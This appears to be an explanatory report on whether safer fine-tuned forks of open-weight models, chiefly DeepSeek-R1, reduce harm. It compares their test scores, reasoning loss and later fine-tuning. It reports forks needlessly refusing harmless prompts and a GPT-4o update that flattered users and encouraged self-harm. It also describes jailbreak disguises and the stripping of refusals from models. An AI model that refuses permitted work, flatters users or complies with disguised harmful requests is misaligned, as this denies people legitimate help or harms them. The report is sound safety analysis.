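# Does a safer version of an already released open-weight AI model reduce real-world harm?

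## Open weights, modified copies and how to count prevented harm

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Well-known examples include DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, Meta's Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models. Some organisations train such a model further so that it behaves more safely, then publish the result under a new name. The result is a safer fork of the original model. RealSafe-R1, Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 and Huawei's DeepSeek-R1-Safe are safer forks of DeepSeek-R1.

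Anyone can still download the original model after a safer fork is published, and existing copies keep working. The harm a fork prevents therefore depends on how much more safely it behaves and how many people run it instead of the original.

### What weights are and what post-training changes

A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many successive layers, and ends with a probability for every word fragment that might come next. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal for releasing advanced models in tiers, describes weights as capturing what the model has learned, which is why releasing them amounts to releasing the model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how people adopt open models, reports that DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights. Someone with those weights,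 some public code and enough hardware can run the whole model without anything further from DeepSeek.

Developers set a model's weights in two stages, pre-training and post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pre-training runs a model through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The resulting model has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, developers train the model further to change how it behaves. They show it examples of good answers, or reward it for outputs that people or automatic checks approve. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes largely from post-training.

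Post-training tends to change how a model uses its knowledge more than the knowledge itself, and it needs far less computing power than pre-training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but a university group without that money can still post-train somebody else's model. This makes both safer and less safe forks possible. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Hobbyists publish thousands of uncensored variants, which are copies whose makers have deliberately removed the model's refusals.

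Besides post-training, many companies use an external filter to make a model's answers safer. The filter is a separate program that checks the model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Because it sits outside the weights, whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to run the filter too. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such tools trivial to disable. A safer fork's changes are in the weights themselves, so copies of the fork keep them unless someone trains them out.

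### How a model reaches its users

A developer usually publishes weights by uploading them to a model registry, a site or tool from which others download models. The largest is Hugging Face, where *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted more than two million models.

Few people run the file exactly as the developer uploaded it. The weights of a large model fill hundreds of gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory holds, so other people make quantised copies, which store each weight with less precision and run on cheaper hardware. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks an eight-billion-weight model from about 16 gigabytes to about 4, but makes its answers somewhat worse. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that mostly reformat other people's models, the largest being lmstudio-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads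 on Hugging Face.

From there, a model can go to a person's laptop, often through Ollama, a tool with its own registry that downloads models and runs them locally. It can also go to a company's servers or to an inference provider, which runs the model on its own machines and sells access, so customers never handle the weights. An application developer may then build a tutoring app or a customer-service chatbot on top of the model, and its users may not know which model it uses.

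Each quantised copy is made from one particular set of weights, so releasing a safer fork doesn't change the existing quantised copies of the original. Somebody has to quantise the fork as well, put it in the other registries and persuade inference providers to host it. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of how models with their refusals removed spread online, distinguishes between published and deployable models. The same distinction applies to safer forks, because a fork that is on Hugging Face without quantised and mirrored copies is published but hardly deployable for application developers.

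### Why nobody can recall a released model

After releasing a model, a company that keeps the weights private can still update its safety filters, cut off a customer, watch for patterns of abuse or switch the system off, as Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't do any of this with their copies.

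In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it ran only on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. A few months later, it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights. Casper and colleagues compare the two cases and note that OpenAI could not have reversed the gpt-oss-120b release, and that people were downloading the model more than three million times a month.

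Deleting a model quickly does not help much either. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

Repackaging makes recall even harder. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* covers a collection in which other people had repackaged each uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, across separate accounts, file formats and registries, so taking down the first upload leaves any repackaged copies online. This average is for uncensored variants. It is probably too low for a popular original model, and a little-used model may well have no other copies.

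According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main hosting sites significantly hinders many casual misusers, though motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or rehosted. A safer fork leaves the original available, and its publisher, a third party, usually has no power to order a takedown. When a company fixes a model on its own servers, every user gets the fix at once, but Tse and colleagues observe that fixes to open-weight models work only where downstream developers choose to adopt them. A safer fork can therefore prevent harm only through people who choose it or use something built by people who chose it.

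### Three kinds of user

Whether people choose the safer version depends a good deal on what they want to do, so the count of prevented harm has to separate users, preferably by intention rather than skill.

Before they open a model, people who intend harm know what they want, such as a working phishing campaign, malware or abusive images of a real person. They choose their tools for that purpose. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report, Second Key Update*, report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People who intend harm differ greatly in means, and Zhang sorts them by six attributes, including technical sophistication, money and the time they are prepared to spend.

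Opportunists misuse whatever model is at hand, usually one that a school, a shop or an app maker has already chosen. For example, a teenager might ask a homework chatbot for a humiliating message about a classmate, or an angry customer might try to get a shop's assistant to write threats. They want to do harm but have no plan, and some give up if the model refuses. Others turn to substitution, which means using another available model when one refuses or is restricted.

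Ordinary deployers are people and organisations that run a model without intending harm, and most of their users intend none either. A clinic might use a model to draft letters, a small firm to answer customers, and a hobbyist to have conversations. Harm in these cases is accidental. For instance, the model might give dangerous medical advice to someone who asked in good faith, or go along with what a user in distress says.

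Tse and colleagues sort those who could misuse open models into four tiers, from ordinary users who leave the weights unchanged to well-resourced actors comparable to a developer's own team. They stress that the tiers interact: a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it, and people with no skill can then download the result. Unlike a clinic, a person who intends harm will look for a model that complies, and they don't need technical skill to use one.

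### The formula

Put together, these pieces give a simple account of what a safer fork achieves over some period, such as a year:

> **harm prevented = the sum over groups of [uses × switching share × (expected harm per use on the original − expected harm per use on the fork)] − any harm the fork adds**

Public health has long used formulas of this kind. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter on safer tobacco products from the National Academies Press, uses MacCoun and Reuter's equation, in which total harm equals harmfulness per use times intensity per user times prevalence of use. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) similarly breaks the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Neither formula includes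 the switching share, which the formula for safer forks needs because the more dangerous model stays available at the same price, usually zero.

*Uses* are the occasions on which a group would have run the original if the fork did not exist. A convenient unit is the session, meaning one conversation or one task. Nobody can count sessions worldwide, since most leave no trace outside the machine they run on. Downloads are the usual substitute, but they are a poor measure of use. Lambert and Brand explain that a download on Hugging Face is any request to the server that holds the model's files, including requests from automatic scripts. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count, while a testing program that fetches the model every night without ever prompting it adds 365 a year. Inference providers know how much text each model processes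 for them, and some publish it, but their customers are only some of the people who use these models.

The *switching share* is the fraction of those uses that go to the fork instead. It is the hardest term to observe because it compares what people do with what they would otherwise have done. Suppose a fork has 10,000 downloads. Only the people who would otherwise have run the original count. Others would have used a different model or none at all, or were researchers studying the fork. Comparing the fork's downloads with the original's gives only a rough idea of scale.

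*Expected harm per use* is the chance that a use leads to a harmful outcome, multiplied by how bad the outcome is. Laboratories commonly measure a related figure, the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model fulfils. A tester can run the same requests through the original and the fork and subtract one rate from the other. But a clinic's staff do not send the model a list of harmful test requests, and a harmful answer may not lead to an injury. Murray and colleagues call capability tests an imperfect proxy for risk, and the same is true of refusal tests. The fork's expected harm per use also has to include the harm that still happens when it refuses an opportunist who then gets the same text from another model.

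*Harm the fork adds* covers whatever goes wrong because the fork exists. This is the fork's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea for open models in general. For most safer forks the added risk is likely to be small, since the original, with the same abilities, is already public. It is not zero, though, because a deployer who trusts the word "safe" might drop an external filter or use the model for something nobody would have risked with the original.

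Of the four terms, only the difference in behaviour per use can be tested directly, and the test measures the model's answers rather than any resulting harm. It is also the figure that a safer fork's publisher can most easily advertise. The other three terms have to be estimated from indirect evidence.

### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. They show how the terms work on one another and estimate nothing about any real model.

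Suppose ordinary deployers and their users run one million sessions a year on an original model, and 20 in every 10,000 sessions end in a harmful outcome. That makes 2,000 harms a year. A safer fork is then released with a rate of 8 in 10,000, which is 60% lower. Every 10,000 sessions that move from the original to the fork prevent 12 harms on average.

| Switching share | Sessions that move | Harms prevented | Harms that remain |
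|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 12 | 1,988 |
| 60% | 600,000 | 720 | 1,280 |
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,200 | 800 |

The fork is equally good in every row, but it prevents 12 of 2,000 harms at a 1% share and 720 at 60%. Suppose its makers have money for one more improvement. At a 1% share, cutting the fork's harm rate to zero would raise the number of harms prevented from 12 to 20. Leaving the model as it is and raising the share to 2% would prevent 24. When few people have switched, effort spent on getting more people to switch can easily prevent more harm than effort spent on improving the model.

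The table assumes that the sessions that move to the fork are typical, which may be wrong. *Principles of Harm Reduction* cites research on seat-belt laws suggesting that unsafe drivers were the least likely to start wearing belts when the law required it. Something similar could happen with models, since a deployer who looks for a safer fork probably took precautions already. If 900,000 of the million sessions are with careful deployers, at 10 harms per 10,000, and 100,000 are with careless ones, at 110 per 10,000, the total is still 2,000 harms. If the fork cuts both rates by 60% and 600,000 sessions move as before, but all of them from careful deployers, it prevents 360 harms instead of 720, a difference that average figures would not show.

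Opportunists add an assumed 50,000 sessions a year, with 100 harms per 10,000 sessions on the original and 20 on the fork. They use what others have deployed, so I am assuming that 60% of their sessions move to the fork, the same share as for deployers. That moves 30,000 sessions and would prevent 240 harms. If half of the people whom the fork stops get what they wanted from another model, the figure drops to 120. It would be 216 if a tenth did and 24 if nine tenths did. The true fraction depends on how much effort people will make to act on a passing impulse.

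The result is different for people who intend harm. If they account for 10,000 uses a year and cause 1,000 harms, a fork that never produces a harmful outcome would prevent 0.1 harms for each use that moves to it, more than eighty times the gain from an ordinary session. But these people already have the original, which does what they want, and they have no use for a model that refuses. Their switching share is therefore zero, and the harm prevented is 10,000 × 0 × 0.1 = 0, however safe the fork is. This would change only if some of their uses moved to the fork, for example because a malicious user didn't know which model a service runs.

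The count so far has treated all harms as equal, but a successful cyberattack on a hospital may outweigh many thousands of bad answers. Murray and colleagues express all harms as expected economic damage per year, which works for ransomware but less well for a suicide. Whatever the unit, weighting by severity makes the group that does not switch matter more, so a fork could prevent most of the harmful incidents in a year but only a small part of the total damage.

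The final subtraction accounts for harm from new users. Suppose the fork's reputation for safety attracts people who would otherwise have used no model. At 8 harms per 10,000 sessions, 15,000 new sessions cause 12 harms, as many as the fork prevents at a 1% share. With more new sessions than that, the fork causes net harm, even though it is safer than the original in every session. At a 60% share, the break-even point is 900,000 new sessions.

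Other safety measures suggest that this kind of offset is real but usually partial. *Principles of Harm Reduction* describes a 1975 study which found that drivers of safer cars drove so much more dangerously that the benefit vanished. Later research overturned that result, finding that people did speed more but deaths and injuries still fell. One study estimated that air bags cut car deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%, with more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists and fewer among people in cars. The chapter also quotes an observation that safety measures users mostly can't see don't measurably change their behaviour. If the same is true of AI models, chatbot users will not grow careless because of a fork they have never heard of, though a deployer who chose the fork for its name might.

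## How safer forks are made and how much safer they test

The makers of a safer fork decide which requests it should refuse, collect examples of good refusals and train a copy of the original model on them. Then they ask both models the same test questions and compare the answers. Several teams did this with DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. They used from 1,000 to about 460,000 training examples and had quite different ideas of what a safe answer is.

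Safer forks of DeepSeek-R1 had room to improve on the original. DeepSeek's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, about equal to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It acknowledges that disguised requests can get the model to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives.

### Making RealSafe-R1

RealSafe-R1 is a family of five models from the Chinese company RealAI and three Chinese universities. The models are based on DeepSeek's distilled models rather than the full 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made the distilled models by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on text generated by the full R1. They have between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, so they run on much cheaper hardware than the full R1.

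DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*RealSafe-R1*, 2025) noticed that this reasoning often mentioned a risk, but the answer did not take it into account. When asked how to hold a large event without the police finding out, R1 wrote that the plan might be illegal but still recommended encrypted messaging and invite-only platforms. They concluded that the model could already recognise many harmful requests and mainly lacked a clear rule for how to respond to them.

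The researchers first gave R1 written safety policies and asked it to decide whether to refuse each request. This sometimes backfired because R1 would reason that a harmful request belonged in a category with looser rules. They settled on a simpler method, using only requests that any reasonable policy would reject and telling R1 to refuse explicitly whenever it found an obvious legal or ethical problem.

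Most of the requests came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset with safety labels. The rest were jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get a model to answer it. R1 wrote its reasoning and an answer for each one, and the researchers discarded every response without a clear refusal. That left 10,000 direct requests and 5,000 jailbreak prompts, each followed by reasoning that identifies the risk and then a refusal. The set contained no harmless requests.

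The last step was supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training that adjusts a model's weights to make it more likely to produce the example text. The researchers went through the 15,000 examples once, in batches of 128, adjusting the weights about 117 times. R1 had also written the text on which DeepSeek trained the distilled models, so the new examples closely resembled what those models already produced. Zhang and colleagues say this similarity is why the models lost little reasoning ability.

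### RealSafe-R1's scores before and after

The researchers used three safety tests. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful requests, and another AI model grades each answer from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a convincing and specific reply. The researchers also ran it with the requests disguised in two ways, by automatic rewording and by misrepresentation. Their WildChat test has 254 harmful prompts that real people sent to ChatGPT. XSTest mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones, many of which only sound alarming.

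The ability tests covered competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench) and whether a model repeats common falsehoods (TruthfulQA).

| Test | 7B original | 7B fork | 32B original | 32B fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain requests (0–1) | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| StrongREJECT, automatic rewording (0–1) | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
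| StrongREJECT, misrepresentation (0–1) | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| WildChat harmful prompts, fully answered | 34.8% | 10.8% | 49.8% | 31.8% |
| XSTest unsafe prompts, fully answered | 54.5% | 1.5% | 69.0% | 15.5% |
| XSTest safe prompts, fully answered | 90.0% | 9.6% | 94.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 95.9% | 95.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 62.2% | 59.1% | 73.6% | 70.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 47.9% | 49.3% | 61.5% | 61.5% |
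| LiveCodeBench | 34.3% | 30.7% | 53.0% | 52.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 38.5% | 45.8% | 64.3% | 71.9% |

The forks performed almost perfectly on plain harmful requests. But the 32-billion-weight fork still fully answered almost a third of the WildChat prompts, which are closer to what people actually type. That rate fell by 36%, compared with 100% for the plain StrongREJECT score. The larger models also refused less than the smaller ones, both before and after training, so the most capable fork kept the most unsafe behaviour.

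Zhang and colleagues report that the 32-billion-weight model's average ability score rose from 69.65 to 70.32. That average includes TruthfulQA, where the fork gained more than seven points. On the other four tests, the average fell from 71.0 to 69.9. That loss is small, and much of it comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems.

### One thousand examples or half a million

STAR-1 is the name of a much smaller safety dataset and of the models its makers trained on it. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) gathered 529,816 harmful instructions from 18 sources and removed duplicates until 40,961 remained. They sorted these into eight categories, such as self-harm and privacy, and wrote a policy for each, drawing on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. R1 then answered each instruction with the relevant policy included in the prompt.

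GPT-4o graded every response on its safety, the soundness of its reasoning and whether it applied the right rules. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly discarding examples from overrepresented sources and categories.

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the 1,000 examples took 45 minutes on eight graphics processors. Averaged over four safety tests, the share of safe responses rose from 45.4% to 93.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 68.4% to 96.1% for the 32-billion-parameter one. The two smallest models scored about 21 points higher when trained on these examples than when trained on all 40,000 from SafeChain, an earlier safety dataset, so the content of the examples evidently matters more than their number.

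RealSafe-R1 and STAR-1 can't be ranked by their makers' own figures because the makers used different tests and judges. *STAR-S* (2026), which presents a rival method, applied both recipes to another model, Qwen3-14B. Without extra training, Qwen3-14B scored 93.6% for safety on plain harmful requests but averaged only 20.8% across six kinds of disguised request. STAR-1's recipe raised that average to 62.5%, and RealSafe-R1's raised it to 86.2%. On the kind of disguise where both did worst, STAR-1's recipe scored 12.9% and RealSafe-R1's scored 42.5%. RealSafe-R1's 5,000 jailbreak examples probably explain part of its lead.

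Microsoft made a fork of the full DeepSeek-R1. According to the fork's page in Microsoft's Azure catalogue, *MAI-DS-R1*, the company combined 110,000 safety examples from the public Tulu 3 dataset with about 350,000 of its own, written in many languages and covering topics where it considered R1 biased. As with the smaller forks, R1 wrote the reasoning and answers. Microsoft then tested the original and the fork on 320 queries from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

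The attack success rate fell from 44.1% to 20.9%, so the fork still fulfilled about one harmful request in five. The rate fell from 18.9% to 1.9% for illegal activities and from 35.7% to 14.3% for chemical and biological threats, but only from 51.9% to 38.5% for cybercrime.

The published rates imply that 80 of the 320 queries asked for copyrighted text and that the number of these fulfilled fell from 60 to 21. That decrease of 39 is more than half of the overall drop of 74. For the other 240 queries, the rate fell from about 34% to 19%. This is a good improvement, but less than the headline figure suggests for anyone mainly worried about physical harm or crime.

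Huawei and Zhejiang University also used the full model for DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which they announced in September 2025. Their description of the framework, *DeepSeek-R1-Safe 框架*, lists four steps: building a safety dataset in Chinese and English, supervised training, reinforcement learning (which rewards the model for good outputs) and testing. Running the fork takes at least eight of Huawei's AI servers, so few deployers could run it themselves.

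According to Reuters' *China's Huawei co-develops DeepSeek model, improves censoring*, Huawei reported that the fork was nearly 100% successful against common harmful content, 40% successful when role play, invented scenarios or coded text disguised the request, and 83% successful overall. Huawei said the overall figure was 8% to 15% higher than those of several other models, including the original R1. If these are percentage points, the original failed in 25% to 32% of cases and the fork in 17%, a reduction in failures of between a third and a half.

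### Different meanings of "safer"

Huawei's "nearly 100%" figure covers more than dangerous requests. Reuters reports that it combines toxic speech, incitement to illegal activities and politically sensitive content, and that Chinese regulators require AI models to reflect "socialist values" before public release. Zhejiang University and Huawei likewise base their training data on laws and "core values". Jackson (2025) reports in *Huawei Unveils 'Safe' DeepSeek Model to Meet China's AI Content Rules* that China's internet regulator was testing models with questions about political topics and President Xi Jinping, and under these rules avoiding a question about Xi counts as safe behavior.

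Microsoft instead trained its fork, MAI-DS-R1, to answer questions on topics that R1 tended to block. It tested both models on 3,300 prompts about these topics in 11 languages. R1 answered 30.7% of them and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%. Microsoft's summary of the training data lists two aims, better responses on blocked topics and fewer harmful outputs (Microsoft, 2025). DeepSeek-R1-Safe could therefore be marked as failing for answering a question about Chinese history, and MAI-DS-R1 for not answering it.

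Answering political questions and refusing harmful ones are separate skills. The American company Perplexity trained a third fork of R1, R1-1776, to remove R1's political restrictions. In Microsoft's tests, it answered 99.1% of the blocked prompts, almost the same share as MAI-DS-R1, but its attack success rate was 48.1%, slightly higher than the original R1's.

China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, published another model called DeepSeek-R1-Safe in March 2025, six months before Huawei's. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the full R1 and six distilled models on about 50,000 examples. They measured safety with a Chinese benchmark whose categories include discrimination, commercial violations and "violation of values". Across the models, refusals of risky questions rose by about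 18 percentage points, while harmful answers fell by about 1.5 points. Before this training, the distilled models had given harmful answers to only 0.9% to 7.1% of these questions, so most of the new refusals replaced answers that hadn't been rated harmful on the benchmark.

Refusing to answer a political question prevents harm only in the view of people who consider the answer harmful. But whether a model answers such questions can still affect who switches to it. Microsoft warns that MAI-DS-R1's political answers may conflict with local laws, which would rule it out for many companies in China. A European newspaper would be unlikely to choose a model that avoids discussing Taiwan.

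### The cost in reasoning ability

Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability through safety training the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026), a November 2026 paper on reducing it, defines the change in reasoning as

> **Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀)**

where θ₀ stands for the model's weights before safety training, θ for the weights afterwards and J for the score on reasoning tests. If Δ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop.

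Estimates of this drop differ by a factor of thirty. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on Qwen, on their DirectRefusal dataset, which pairs 1,000 harmful questions with very short reasoning and a flat refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average reasoning accuracy fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training on 1,000 SafeChain examples, which contain longer reasoning, lowered accuracy by only 7 percentage points but left 30.8% of answers harmful.

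Training on the STAR-1 data gave contradictory results. Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 1.1 points across five models. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of 17 points for s1.1-7B trained on the same data.

| Model | Safety data | Reasoning before | Reasoning after | Learning rate (RealSafe-R1 = 1) |
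|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 63.4% | 32.5% | 10 |
| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 63.4% | 56.3% | 10 |
| s1.1-7B | STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 10 |
| R1-distilled 7B | STAR-1 | 60.4% | 57.4% | 2 |
| R1-distilled 32B | RealSafe-R1 | 71.0% | 69.9% | 1 |

The averages cover different tests, so only the drop within each row means much. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the safety examples and the model's own way of writing. Training on text unlike anything the model would produce changes many of its behaviors at once, including those it needs for mathematics. To test this, they had s1.1-7B rephrase the safety examples before training on them. With DirectRefusal, rephrasing raised accuracy after training from 18.5% to 48.7%, and safety stayed above 96%. With STAR-1, it raised accuracy by only 3.4 points, so this mismatch leaves most of the accuracy loss there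 unexplained.

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, may account for some of the rest. The teams with large losses used a rate five times that used for STAR-1 and ten times that used for RealSafe-R1. But the learning rate can't be the whole explanation either, because losses also varied at the same high rate. Huang and colleagues used that rate to train the R1-distilled 32-billion-weight model on each of their two datasets. DirectRefusal lowered its GPQA score by 15 points, while SafeChain, which an R1 model had written, lowered it by one. However, SafeChain also reduced its harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

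*ThinkSafe* (2026) also supports the mismatch explanation. It has a model generate its own safety examples and finds a favourable balance of safety and reasoning for both Qwen3 and R1-distilled models.

The published forks of DeepSeek-R1 probably lost little capability, because R1 generated their training data and their makers trained them lightly. Huawei reports a loss below 1%. Microsoft's scores hardly changed on most tests, going from 86.7% to 87.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Anyone who applies a ready-made safety dataset to an unrelated model risks a larger loss.

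### Needless refusals

A fork can keep all its mathematical ability and still refuse harmless requests. RealSafe-R1's 32-billion-weight version refused to say how best to execute a risky plan, apparently because of the word "execute". The share of XSTest's safe prompts that it answered in full fell from 94.0% to 79.2%. The share fell from 90.8% to 56.8% for the eight-billion-weight version and from 90.0% to 9.6% for the seven-billion-weight version. Zhang and colleagues call the increase in refusals "slight", which is hard to accept for the seven-billion-weight version. They suspect that a lack of harmless examples in the training data caused the increase.

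XSTest's safe prompts are deliberately borderline, unlike most everyday requests, but innocent questions that sound alarming could still easily outnumber harmful ones. As an example with invented frequencies, suppose that of every 100,000 sessions, 100 contain a harmful prompt like those in WildChat and 1,000 contain a safe prompt like those in XSTest. At the measured rates, the 32-billion-weight fork would fully answer 18 fewer harmful prompts and 148 fewer harmless ones than the original. For the seven-billion-weight fork, the figures would be 24 and 804. Deployers will hear about the needless refusals from customers but may never notice the harmful answers that were prevented. Some will return to the original model, which lowers the switching share.

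STAR-1 has the same problem. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter R1-distilled model before and after STAR-1 training. The training raised refusals of harmless questions on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4%. The paper also tested both versions on harmful requests whose parts were scattered through a long text, so that the model had to infer the aim. The original gave unsafe responses about 66% of the time, and the STAR-1 version still did so 45% of the time.

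Wang and colleagues reduced needless refusals by writing 915 harmless variants of their harmful requests and including them in the training. Across two models, the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the models did not refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%. That may well be a good trade for a general customer-service model, because a fork that deployers keep using prevents more harm than a stricter one that they drop.

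### What later fine-tuning does to the added safety

Many developers fine-tune a model on their own data, such as past customer emails or worked exercises, before using it. In its model card for MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft suggests fine-tuning the model for uses such as tutoring systems and coding assistants.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues found that such training can weaken a model's refusals even when its developers mean no harm and the data contain nothing harmful. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites four further studies that found the same with ordinary instruction data. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), the damage depends on which harmless examples a developer uses. The damage is therefore hard to predict from the topic of the data alone.

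Huang and colleagues tested three reasoning models that other teams had made by training the same Qwen model to reason at length. None of those teams was trying to make the model less safe. The original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of test questions. That rate rose to 29.5% for LIMO, which was trained on just 817 examples, mostly mathematics, and to 60.4% for s1.1-32B, which was trained on about 1,000 reasoning examples.

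The effect isn't universal. Zhang, Lei and colleagues compared DeepSeek's six distilled models with the models they were built from. Four were worse at identifying risky content in Chinese and two were better. One of the two, a Llama model with eight billion weights, improved by 7 points, perhaps because the new training contained a lot of Chinese.

In late 2026, researchers were still investigating why refusals are so fragile, for example in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026). *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* collects several partial explanations. Safety training seems to act mainly on the first few words of an answer and on a small part of the weights, and a model tends to drift back towards what it learned in pre-training, which used far more data.

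These explanations probably also apply to safer forks. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse effectively, which suggests that safety training mostly activates something the model already knows. Such a small change may not survive much further training. The published scores for RealSafe-R1, STAR-1 and MAI-DS-R1 were measured on the models as released, so it is unclear how much of their added safety remains after a typical developer fine-tunes them.

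Developers can deal with this by testing the model again afterwards and repeating the safety training if necessary. Retraining a mid-sized model on a dataset as small as STAR-1 would take less than an hour. Developers who don't know about the problem will skip these steps, and their product may then behave much like the original model even though its documentation names the safer fork.

### Filtering the pre-training data

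Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove it. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out by removing the relevant documents from the training data before pre-training. Casper and colleagues review several studies in which this substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological threats. They conclude that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering can be a more durable safeguard, since it leaves less knowledge for later fine-tuning to restore.

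Filtering training data doesn't durably stop a model from using toxic language or being generally willing to help with harmful requests, and it had little effect in one test on OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also hard to filter out knowledge of how to break into computers without losing knowledge of how to defend them. One filtering method used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it discarded many harmless documents.

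The main obstacle to making a safer fork is that a third party gets the model after it has learned from its pre-training data. Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has absorbed it. Filtering the data at that point means training a new model from the beginning, which few organisations can afford. Of the two methods, a company like RealAI can therefore use only refusal training, which is more vulnerable to later fine-tuning.

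### From benchmark scores to harm per use

A benchmark score depends heavily on the test and is not the chance that a real session goes wrong. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite an experiment by the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which automatically generated jailbreaks succeeded against R1 on all 50 HarmBench prompts. Microsoft measured an attack success rate of 44.1% for the same model with 320 HarmBench queries. The original 32-billion-weight distilled model fully answered 49.8% of the harmful WildChat prompts used by Zhang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues chose different WildChat prompts and graded for unsafe content instead of refusal, and they judged 20.0% of the same model's responses unsafe.

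Combining plain and disguised requests in one figure makes it even harder to interpret. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops standard AI tests, treats safety on ordinary prompts and resistance to jailbreaks as related but separate properties. If Huawei's overall 83% is an average across all test cases, with nearly 100% on plain requests and 40% on disguised ones, a little over a quarter of the cases were disguised. The same model would score about 70% if half were disguised. An opportunist who types a request once and gives up will mostly encounter the model's safety on ordinary prompts, while someone who keeps rewording the request will test its resistance to jailbreaks.

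The tests also grade the text of an answer, not its consequences. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reproduces the instructions for StrongREJECT's AI judge, which scores whether the model refused and how convincing and specific its answer was. The judge's written reasoning must mention any errors in the answer, but the judge doesn't score correctness, and when in doubt it must choose the higher score. Confident but useless instructions for a weapon could therefore score as high as ones that work.

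Comparing two models on one test avoids some of these problems. For harmful requests, expected harm per use is roughly

> **chance of a harmful request × chance that the model fulfils it × chance that the answer leads to harm × severity**

A benchmark estimates the second factor. If the other three are the same for the original and the fork, a relative drop in the second factor lowers the whole product by the same percentage, even though nobody knows how common harmful requests are. The 36% drop on WildChat prompts would then mean 36% less expected harm from requests of that kind. The real reduction would be smaller if people reword refused requests or switch to another model, or if the requests that still get through are the more dangerous ones.

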